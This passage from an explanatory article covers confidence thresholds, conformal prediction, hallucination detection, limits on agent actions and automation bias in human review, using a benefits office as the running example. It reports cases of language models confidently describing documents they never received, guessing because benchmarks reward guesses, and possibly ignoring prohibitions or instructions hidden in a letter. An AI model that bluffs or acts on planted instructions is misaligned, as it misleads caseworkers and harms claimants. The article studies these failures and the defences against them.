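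In recent experiments, the confidence threshold and the share of cases handled automatically varied widely between systems. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a detector of AI-written peer reviews, classified 79% of reviews automatically at a threshold of 0.80, with 94.7% accuracy. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a threshold of 0.53 let a language-model agent act on 62% of its answers with 95% accuracy. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), which classifies defects in industrial surfaces, required a confidence of 0.90 and a clear lead over the second-best category, and sent 87.78% of cases to people. A threshold chosen for one system is therefore of little use in another, and it may not work as well on new cases even in the same system. In the experiment with the language-model agent, a threshold chosen to give 97% accuracy with another scoring method gave only 94.2% on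 new cases, nearly twice the intended error rate.

When a problem is rare, each kind of decision needs its own curve, so the benefits office needs one for payments and one for suspensions. If the office automatically pays the 93.5% of claims that the model doesn't flag, only 0.4% of those payments are wrong, but they include a fifth of all ineligible claims.

Since its 2014 survey, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used referral when turning written descriptions of workplace injuries into standard codes. To choose a threshold, the bureau tried several, using the model's code above each one and a human coder's below it, and compared the combined results with a reference set. The model assigned 26% of occupation codes for 2014 and 90% for 2019, according to the bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025). A wrong code distorts a statistic but doesn't take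 away anyone's income, so errors do less harm here than at a benefits office.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* tested software on past mammograms. When the software decided every case, the share of cancers it found was 2.6 percentage points lower than a radiologist's. When it decided only the 63% of cases where it was confident and left the rest to the radiologist, together they found a share 2.6 points higher than the radiologist alone.

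Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed a later version in use at 12 German sites, in a study of 461,818 women. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and warned radiologists if they cleared one that it rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with its support, compared with 5.7 without it. They could still read every examination, and they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 that the software had tagged as normal in the supported group. The study only simulated leaving the tagged examinations unread, and in that simulation detection was still 16.7% higher than without the software.

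These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed don't appear in the figures.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction sets the cut-off by a calculation that comes with a guarantee. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, as *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) recounts. Its output is a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. At the benefits office, with an error allowance (α) of 10%, it would work like this:

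1. Take n checked claims that the model did not train on, say 999.
2. Give each claim a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. An eligible claimant with a 0.4% probability of being ineligible gets a score of 0.004.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and find the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 900th score. Suppose it is 0.015.
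4. For a new claim, work out the score that each possible answer would have, and keep the answers with scores of 0.015 or less.
5. If exactly one answer remains, act on it. If both or neither remain, refer the claim.

For a new claim with a 0.4% probability of ineligibility, the method keeps only "eligible", so the office pays the claim. If the probability is 40%, the two answers score 0.4 and 0.6, so the method keeps neither and the claim goes to a person.

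The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new claim comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, and their order doesn't matter, then its true score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined list. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the correct answer. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model leaves more claims without a single clear answer.

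But the 90% is an average over all claims. The sets could omit the correct answer for every ineligible claim, and for 8% of the eligible ones, and still meet the target. Singh and colleagues found something close to this on real data. They ran seven types of model on 15 public datasets, including credit, fraud and hospital records, with a 90% target. For the rarer outcome, the sets contained the correct answer only 30.5% of the time on average. In data on truck components, of which 1.7% failed, coverage of the failures was 0.8% with some models. (An empty set counts as a failure here, even though it would lead to a referral.)

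The usual remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each outcome. In the same experiments, this raised coverage of the rarer outcome to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of cases sent for review from 12.5% to 38.3%. A version that also weighed costs referred 71.9% of cases. Its average cost in the paper's main comparison is very low, but that figure includes almost nothing for the reviews themselves. When a review cost half as much as a wrongful flag, the saving over a cost-based threshold without referral was a more believable 38.6%. The paper is also inconsistent about isotonic regression. Its text reports fewer referrals with random forests, while its table shows an increase from 26% to 41%.

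The benefits office needs to know what share of the people it suspends are ineligible, and even a guarantee for each outcome does not provide that. For eligible claimants, the guarantee covers only the share whose set includes "eligible". If that share is guaranteed to be at least 90%, up to 9,800 eligible claimants a year could have sets without "eligible", and the office would suspend those left with "ineligible" alone. Only 2,000 claims in total are ineligible, so most of the automatic suspensions could be wrong, which is the base-rate problem again.

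### Inputs unlike the training data

Both calibration and the conformal guarantee assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Inputs that fall outside a model's training data include new kinds of case, corrupted data and malicious inputs, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). The model's own probability is a poor guide to spotting them. An income far above any in the training claims may push the score further in the same direction, so the model can be most confident about the cases least like its training data.

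The office can run separate checks on a claim before it acts on the score. Simple checks refer a claim to a person if it has a missing field, an impossible date or a value outside the range in the training data. Others measure the distance between a claim and its nearest neighbours among the training claims, and refer the most distant 1%. Such checks also refer unusual claims that are easy to decide, and they miss new situations that look ordinary in the recorded data.

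Sometimes a person's knowledge of events is a better way to spot doubtful predictions. For 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sent every injury record that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to human coders, because the cases were new and numerous. The share of occupation codes assigned automatically fell from 90% to 65%. The Bureau then added covid cases to the training data, and the share recovered to 81% the next year. The keyword rule was crude, and it relied on staff recognising that the cases were new.

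A change in the cases can make a system's threshold unsuitable even if the system ranks cases as well as before. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently on 9,266 cases at 12 London sites, using thresholds they had set on 2016 data. In roughly the first two weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. It ranked cancers above normal images as well as before. After the team reset the thresholds, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system had no influence on care, so the mistake did not cause any unnecessary recalls.

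A new threshold can't help if the confidence ranking has deteriorated. Rabanser and Papernot tested models on artificially corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a different hospital system. The more the images differed from the training data, the more errors the models made with high confidence. To find out whether the problem is the threshold or the ranking, an organisation needs correct answers for a sample of the new cases, including some with very high confidence scores.

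### When equally good models disagree

Two models can have the same overall accuracy and still give different answers for one person. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that this can happen even when both models learn from the same dataset, because training can involve random steps. The benefits office could train ten models that perform equally well and compare their scores for each claim. If the scores average 97.5% but range from 80% to 99.9%, the case for automatic suspension depends partly on chance, so the office should refer the claim to a person. A range from 30% to 60% wouldn't change the decision, because the claim would go to a person anyway.

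*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) also stresses where disagreement lies relative to the decision threshold. It finds that disagreement may be far less severe than a worst-case calculation suggests, and raises the possibility of resolving any remaining ambiguity in favour of the person being assessed. Freiesleben and colleagues go further, treating such disagreement as grounds for reversing a decision, but referring a decision to a person needs much less justification than reversing it.

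Evidence is mixed on whether disagreement between models helps identify doubtful predictions beyond what a model's confidence already shows. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025), a model predicted which laboratory experiments on enhancers, a type of DNA sequence, would succeed. Skipping the 20% of experiments with the most disagreement gave a 10.7% higher success rate than choosing which to skip by confidence. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight image models with human labellers on two datasets. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with disagreement among people (0.24 to 0.55), and measuring disagreement between models improved the correlation only modestly.

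Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models that learn from the same data can share a mistake. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), combining models reduced disagreement on every dataset, but some predictions on X-rays remained consistently wrong. Methods that reconcile the models' predictions can also remove the disagreement that warns of a doubtful prediction. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports reductions in disagreement of around 87% or more. An office that used such a method would have to record the original disagreement first to keep the warning.

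### Errors that no score reveals

A score is based on a person's record, which may be wrong. Suppose the office attaches a stranger's pay record to a claim, and the pay is far too high for the benefit. The model and nine others each give a 99% probability that the claimant is ineligible. The claim resembles thousands in the training data, and its prediction set contains only one answer. None of these checks flags the claim, because the prediction is correct for the data in the file.

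Only information from outside the file can expose this error. The office can compare the claim with a second source or ask the claimant before suspending anything, as HMRC eventually did. It should also send a random sample of confident decisions for review, because referring only doubtful cases leaves the others untested. The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly holds back a sample of cases for continual reassessment.

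Evidence can also be incomplete without being wrong. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) considers automated job interviews, where an applicant's partial answer may not support either a good or a bad assessment, whatever the model's confidence. It proposes explicit conditions that the evidence must meet before a system acts, though it does not claim that they improve decisions. A benefits office could similarly refuse to score a claim until it has recent proof of income, but this would delay people who struggle to get that proof.

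### Who waits, and who gets the remaining errors

Referral can lower the average error rate and do little for the people with the most errors. Suppose that the office tests its system on 10,000 claims, including 1,000 from people who have recently arrived in the country:

| | Recent arrivals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors if the system decides all of them | 100 (10%) | 450 (5%) |
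| Claims referred | 500 | 1,500 |
| Errors among claims still decided automatically | 80 of 500 (16%) | 45 of 7,500 (0.6%) |

The overall error rate of automatic decisions falls from 5.5% to 1.6%. Among recent arrivals it rises from 10% to 16%, because the model makes most of its errors about them with high confidence. If reviewers are always right, total errors fall by a fifth for recent arrivals and by nine-tenths for everyone else. Recent arrivals are also three times as likely as others to wait for a review.

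*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that referral can widen gaps in accuracy in this way, and can even reduce accuracy for the groups that already had the worst results, because uncertain predictions are concentrated in groups with little training data. But unequal referral rates are not always a sign of unfairness. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined a model that predicts pupils' answers to maths questions and abstains in 20% of cases. It abstained in 19–22% of cases for every gender group, but in 15–18% for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the age gap to older pupils getting harder questions. At a benefits office, harder claims might explain a similar gap, but the groups referred more often would still wait longer for their money.

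At a minimum, the office should report error rates, referral rates and waiting times for each group. It can also calibrate each group separately and calculate a conformal cut-off for each combination of group and outcome. All of this requires records of who belongs to which group, and using different thresholds for different people may be unlawful. Some combinations also have very few cases. If 4% of claimants are self-employed and 2% of those are ineligible, the office receives only 80 such claims a year, and has to identify them before it can use them.

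*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes that a system abstain only when the data are strong enough to reject both possible answers for a subgroup. This avoids referring cases to a person merely because the subgroup is small. But a very small subgroup rarely has enough data to reject either answer, so the system would still decide its claims automatically, even though it has the least evidence for them.

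## Checking the text and actions of language models

A score-based referral rule needs a fixed list of possible answers, such as "eligible" and "ineligible". Text from a language model has no such list, because many different wordings would be correct. The probability of one wording is a poor guide to whether its content is true, and false sentences read as smoothly as true ones.

Suppose a claim at the office depends on whether the claimant is fit to work. Her medical file has 30 documents, and a language model summarises it in ten sentences. In January her family doctor wrote that she could do light work. In June a specialist found that her condition had become much worse and that she could not work at all. All ten sentences of the summary are true. They cover the January letter and nine other things in the file but leave out the June report, so a caseworker who relies on the summary will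 wrongly reject her claim.

Omissions like this may be common. The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026) describes research at Georgetown University and the University of Washington in which AI summaries left out 51.6% of central details on average.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes false statements that conflict with facts about the world from those that conflict with the documents or instructions the model received. Checking a summary against a patient's file won't reveal errors in the file itself, such as a scan that belongs to another patient.

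### Comparing each claim with its source

The most direct way to check a summary is to split it into separate claims and look for support for each in the file. For example, "She had surgery in March and returned to light work in May" contains two claims. Software finds the passages most relevant to each claim, and a model trained to compare texts classifies them as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not addressing it. The office can then remove unsupported claims or show them to the caseworker beside the relevant passages.

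A program that follows fixed rules can do some of this checking with little computation. It can test whether a cited document exists, whether a date is possible, and whether a quotation appears word for word in the source. But a quotation can pass that test and still reverse the source's meaning, as when "able to work" is taken from a sentence that reads "not yet able to work".

A database lookup finds invented references, but finding content that the cited source doesn't support requires reading the source. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports rates of both errors for Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions in the HalluHard benchmark. Web search cut the rate of references that failed the existence check from 38.6% to 7%, while the rate of unsupported content fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

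### Measuring disagreement between answers

If there is no source to compare with, the office can ask the same question several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer with little behind it tends to change. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary "confabulations". Their method compares meanings, so that a change of wording doesn't count as disagreement:

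1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each group, pᵢ, and then the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose that the question is when a claimant stopped working. Seven answers mean March 2024, two mean March 2023 and one means May 2024. Then:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

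Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the score is −1 × ln 1 = 0.

A score of 0 shows only that the model is consistent. If a letter in the file gives the wrong year and all ten answers repeat it, they score 0, just as ten correct answers would. The same happens when the model repeats a misconception it learned in training. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with systematic errors. The method can also raise false alarms. In one of their examples, it treated answers with a full date and answers with only the year as having different meanings.

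Checking a long text takes more steps, because two good biographies of the same person may cover different things. The researchers broke each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. With just one question per claim, a ten-claim summary would need 30 extra answers, in addition to writing the questions and comparing the answers' meanings.

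### Model judges and internal-state probes

A second language model can act as a judge of whether the output is correct. Judges cope well with varied wording. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared two ways of grading short answers against labels checked separately in the study. A model judge agreed with the labels on 97.1% of 240 replies, while a fixed text-matching rule agreed on 83.8%. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, used his own biography as the answer key. The best judges reached a high F1 score of 0.93 on known falsehoods, though only on questions about his own life. (F1 combines the share of falsehoods caught with the share of alarms that are right.)

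In both tests the correct answers were already known. A judge without the claimant's file can only assess whether a summary sounds plausible, and false summaries usually do. Even with the file, a judge is itself prone to hallucination and requires substantial extra computation, as *HalluScan* (2026) points out.

A probe is a small classifier that checks a model's answers using hidden states, the long lists of numbers the model computes while producing text. Developers record the hidden states for answers they have already marked as true or false, and train the probe to tell the two apart. The probe can then score new answers with little extra computation. It can catch errors that the model repeats every time, provided that the training examples included similar ones. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an office that uses a model through an online service usually doesn't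 have. A method of this type performed worse when Farquhar and colleagues applied it to a different set of questions from the one it was trained on.

### How many errors the checks catch

Researchers usually compare these methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A method no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of tasks and models, and about 0.69 to 0.70 for the alternatives.

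Later comparisons are less favourable. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. These are averages of their results for four open models:

| Method | Question answering | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the model states | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Improbability of the wording | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
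| Contradictions between samples | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Hidden-state probe (SAPLMA) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The probe had an advantage because it trained on examples from the same datasets. The models were also small, and another language model labeled answers as right or wrong. Still, no method exceeded 0.70 on summaries with any of the four models.

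An office can roughly convert an AUROC into the share of errors it would catch, if the warning scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width. If the office accepts false alarms on 10% of the right outputs, it would catch about 44% of the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79, and about 21% with 0.63. With 0.53 it would catch 12%, hardly better than the 10% it would catch by flagging at random. If 500 of 10,000 summaries contained a falsehood, an office with an AUROC of 0.63 would catch about 100 of them and raise 950 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

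Other studies disagree about how well semantic entropy works. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports a score of 0.826 for it on trivia questions, ahead of two probes at 0.745 and 0.801, but found that every method did much worse on medical questions. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.825 for a combination of 31 signals. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), a method that needs only one answer beat semantic entropy in 72% of comparisons. The last two papers were testing their own methods against semantic entropy. The results probably differ partly because the tasks do. A trivia question has one short answer, so answers that differ in meaning suggest an error, whereas two good summaries can differ in meaning because they select different facts.

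Checking methods differ more predictably in how much computation they need than in how accurate they are. Li and colleagues found that methods requiring repeated answers consistently used more computation than those that reuse information from a single answer. For the benefits office, it makes sense to run fixed rules on every summary, compare every claim with the file, and save repeated sampling for single facts that could decide a case, such as the date someone stopped working.

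### The incentive to guess

These checks would have fewer errors to catch if models admitted uncertainty more often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average (0.1 points) than admitting uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

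They propose telling the model in advance that it should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive exactly when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. With t at 75%, a mistake loses 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model does better by abstaining.

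In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard in which four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers were inconsistent. The reported scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of questions, while its correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this safeguard, even though it removed two-thirds of the errors.

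There is weaker evidence that stating a threshold changes what models do. The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all of them would have scored higher by never answering. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models in more detail. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes. Applying a threshold outside the model, to a recalibrated confidence score, gave better control. But when Moon calibrated the score on one set of questions and used it on another, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than never answering.

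Moon's results mean that an office can't make a model cautious by putting a percentage in its instructions. They don't refute the argument about incentives, which concerns how developers choose and train models.

A second reply is that guessing is not the only source of falsehoods. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that models also reproduce common human misconceptions. Better scoring would do little about errors that a model makes with full confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument about incentives beyond benchmarks, noting that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so training can reward confidence directly.

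Before choosing a model, an office can test whether it guesses. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a trial in which 57 models answered questions about invented species and could reply "NA". Depending on the model, the share of invented species that received a made-up answer ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The office could similarly ask about a hospital stay that is not in the file.

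### Checking actions

Some systems use a language model to search records, fill in forms or send letters by operating other software, known as tools. The final message from such a system can look fine even when earlier steps went wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists problems the message can hide, including loops, invalid inputs to a tool, half-finished tasks and correct answers reached through unsafe actions.

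The office therefore needs a log of every tool call, with its inputs and result, and rules about the order of the calls. The software can then enforce the month's notice by blocking a suspension unless the log shows that the office sent a letter a month earlier and that a staff member has read any reply. Tool calls suit these rules because they have a fixed format, with a tool name, a claim number and a date. But the rules catch only the sequences that someone thought to forbid, and a call made in the right order can still contain the wrong claimant's number.

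If the office can't fully undo an action, a person should confirm it first. For example, the office can restore a suspended payment, but not a tenancy the claimant lost in the meantime. The person confirming should see the exact call, with the claimant's name, the payment, the date and the evidence. A description written by the model isn't enough, because it may be wrong in the same way as the action. If anything in the call changes after approval, the software should ask again. Requests for confirmation have to be rare enough for people to read them. The system can therefore search and draft without asking, but must stop for confirmation before it suspends a payment, deletes a record or sends a letter.

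Limits on permissions work even when nobody notices an error. A system that summarises medical files needs to read only one claimant's file, and only while it works on that claim. It doesn't need access to payments. Without that access, it can't suspend anyone's payments, even if it misreads a document or somebody hides an instruction in a letter. The software that runs the tools should enforce the limit, since a model may not follow a prohibition in its instructions. The system could still cause the same harm indirectly by writing a misleading summary that a caseworker acts on.

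### Finding the missing report

The June report could have gone missing in two ways. First, an upload or a search may have failed, so the model never received it. Such a failure is hard to notice because models often answer anyway. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) cites an OpenAI test in which the company's o3 model answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time.

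Alternatively, the model may have received all 30 documents and left this one out. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a study in which a tool built into hospital records regularly invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of the record. A researcher quoted in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* says models tend to concentrate on the beginning of their input, so they may be more likely to miss a report near the end of a long file.

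The checks would perform as follows:

| Check | Model never received the report | Model received it but left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each claim in the summary with the file | Misses it | Misses it |
| Sample ten summaries and compare them | Misses it, because all ten omit it | May find it, if some of the ten mention it |
| Ask a judge that has the whole file to look for omissions | May find it | May find it |
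| Probe the model's hidden states for false statements | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| Compare the file's list of documents with the log of those the model received | Finds it | Misses it |
| Compare the key facts in each document with the summary | Finds it, if it picks the right facts | Finds it, if it picks the right facts |

Comparing claims with the file fails because it only checks what the summary says against the documents, and every claim in this summary has support. However, if the summary had said the claimant was fit for light work *now*, a search of the whole file might have found the June report, which would contradict that claim.

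Semantic entropy for long texts fails for a similar reason. It generates questions from the claims in the summary, so none of the questions cover a report that the summary omits.

The office therefore also needs to start from the documents and check that the summary covers them. Comparing the list of documents with the log is simple. If the file holds 30 documents and the model received 29, the software stops and names the missing one. Comparing the documents' contents with the summary is harder. If 30 documents yield 60 facts and a ten-sentence summary has room for 15, the check will report 45 omissions, most of them harmless. The office can narrow the check to the facts it needs to apply its eligibility rules. For this claim, the summary would have to include the most recent opinion on fitness for work and any earlier opinion that conflicts with it.

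A model would have to extract those facts, and it could overlook the June report too. Published research offers little help in estimating how often this would happen. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, included only 21 sources, five of them empirical. The office can measure it directly by having experienced staff choose 300 past files in which one document decided the claim, prepare summaries that leave that document out, and run the check on them. If the check catches all 300 omissions, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 1% for files like those. If it catches 240, one decisive omission in five would still reach a caseworker, who can't tell from the summary alone that anything is missing. The screen should therefore list all 30 documents beside the summary, with the newest medical report at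 the top, and mark the ones the summary doesn't draw on.

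## Making human review catch errors

HMRC staff, not software, made each decision to suspend a Child Benefit payment, yet most of the families that lost payments in the first rollout were eligible. Many organisations also rely on a reviewer to check an automated output before it takes effect. This check protects people only if reviewers notice mistakes and act on them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Second, the policies create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt faulty algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green discusses an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened child-welfare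 calls caught many of a scoring tool's errors.

### What imperfect review leaves behind

The benefits office's model flags 6,500 claims a year, 4,900 of them wrongly. Suppose that reviewers check every flag, clear 70% of the wrongful ones and uphold all the correct ones:

| | Cleared | Suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags | 3,430 | 1,470 |
| Correct flags | 0 | 1,600 |
| Total | 3,430 | 3,070 |

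The reviewers spare 3,430 people, but 48% of the suspensions are still wrongful. To get that share below 10%, they would have to clear more than 96% of the wrongful flags.

Imperfect review also changes which claims the office should refer. The earlier thresholds assumed that a review costs 30 and always reaches the right answer. If reviewers let 30% of wrongful flags through, an eligible claimant whose claim goes to review has a 30% chance of a wrongful suspension, which costs 900. For a claim with probability p of being ineligible, the expected costs are now:

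- pay: 1,500 × p
- refer: 30 + (1 − p) × 0.3 × 900

With these reviewers, referring a claim is cheaper than paying it only when p, the chance that the claim is ineligible, is above about 17%, compared with 2% when reviewers are perfect. The office would therefore save money by paying a claim with a 10% chance of being ineligible without review. The 17% figure assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors at every score.

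### Why reviewers miss errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer suspends an eligible claimant because the system flagged them. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

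*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures describe how people respond to supposed AI advice and don't predict error rates in a real clinic.

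Other experiments found less bias, or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four without such evidence all used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dratsch's readers were radiologists looking at mammograms.

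The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. People corrected fewer wrong suggestions if they had a more favourable attitude to AI or if a correction took extra work. A benefits office discourages corrections in the same way if upholding a flag takes one click but clearing it requires a written explanation.

Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Three in four of the benefits office's flags are wrong, so its reviewers see errors often. But among the claims the model doesn't flag, only about one in 234 is ineligible. Someone who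 checked eight of these a day would see an error about every six weeks. A better model would make errors rarer among the flags as well, so the office can't assume that reviewers will still catch 70% after an upgrade.

Human overseers also work to a tight schedule with many cases, Green told the Financial Times, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025). Suppose a proper check at the benefits office takes 45 minutes and a reviewer can spend six hours a day on checks, 220 days a year. The 6,500 flags then require almost four reviewers. If the office employs two, they have about 24 minutes for each flag and will have to skip part of the checking.

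If another person's pay record is in the file by mistake, it will mislead a reviewer who sees only what the system saw, however much time and care she takes. If such records cause 30% of the wrongful flags, she can clear at most the other 70% from the file alone.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Reviewers can also make results worse by overturning correct outputs, so counting the errors they catch isn't enough to show whether review helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to put different tasks on one scale. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, people or AI.

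Results depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination improved on them by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments show both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

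With the hotel reviews, the AI alone got 27 in every 100 wrong, and people using the AI got 31 wrong. If people corrected ten of the AI's errors, they must have changed 14 of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The pattern also holds for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

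The benefits office may still have good reason to keep its reviewers despite these averages. Most of the experiments measured overall performance on a task, whereas the office cares more about some errors than others, and the law may require a person to decide. The office can run the same comparison by having staff decide a few hundred carefully checked claims without the model. If the model does better than staff who have the same file, asking them to second-guess it from that file will probably add errors, so they need information that the model lacks.

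### Where review worked

Staff had such information in the best field trial so far. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a randomly chosen share of the trial's 4,681 cases, the teams could look at a machine-learning model's score from 1 to 20, which predicted whether the child would be placed in foster care within two years. The model used past child-welfare records, while the workers also had the details of the new allegation and discussed each case together.

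Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. The teams didn't simply follow the scores, and notes from their meetings suggest that the tool led them to pay more attention to things it didn't measure, such as recent changes in the family. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the finding that people and the algorithm together would do better than full automation comes from a simulation. The workers were also using a score to set priorities, not checking a finished decision. Still, the trial measured harm to children, which few studies of human review do.

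Some medical trials are also encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI system. Of 5,264 assisted readings, 477 (9.1%) went from wrong to right and 32 (0.6%) became less accurate. However, the system's developers ran the trial. The low share of harmful changes also depends partly on how often the system was wrong, so a hospital can't infer from it what proportion of wrong suggestions its pathologists would reject.

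*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians copied a chatbot's assessments in ordinary practice. A classifier could barely distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot from those of physicians who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't measure whether the physicians noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

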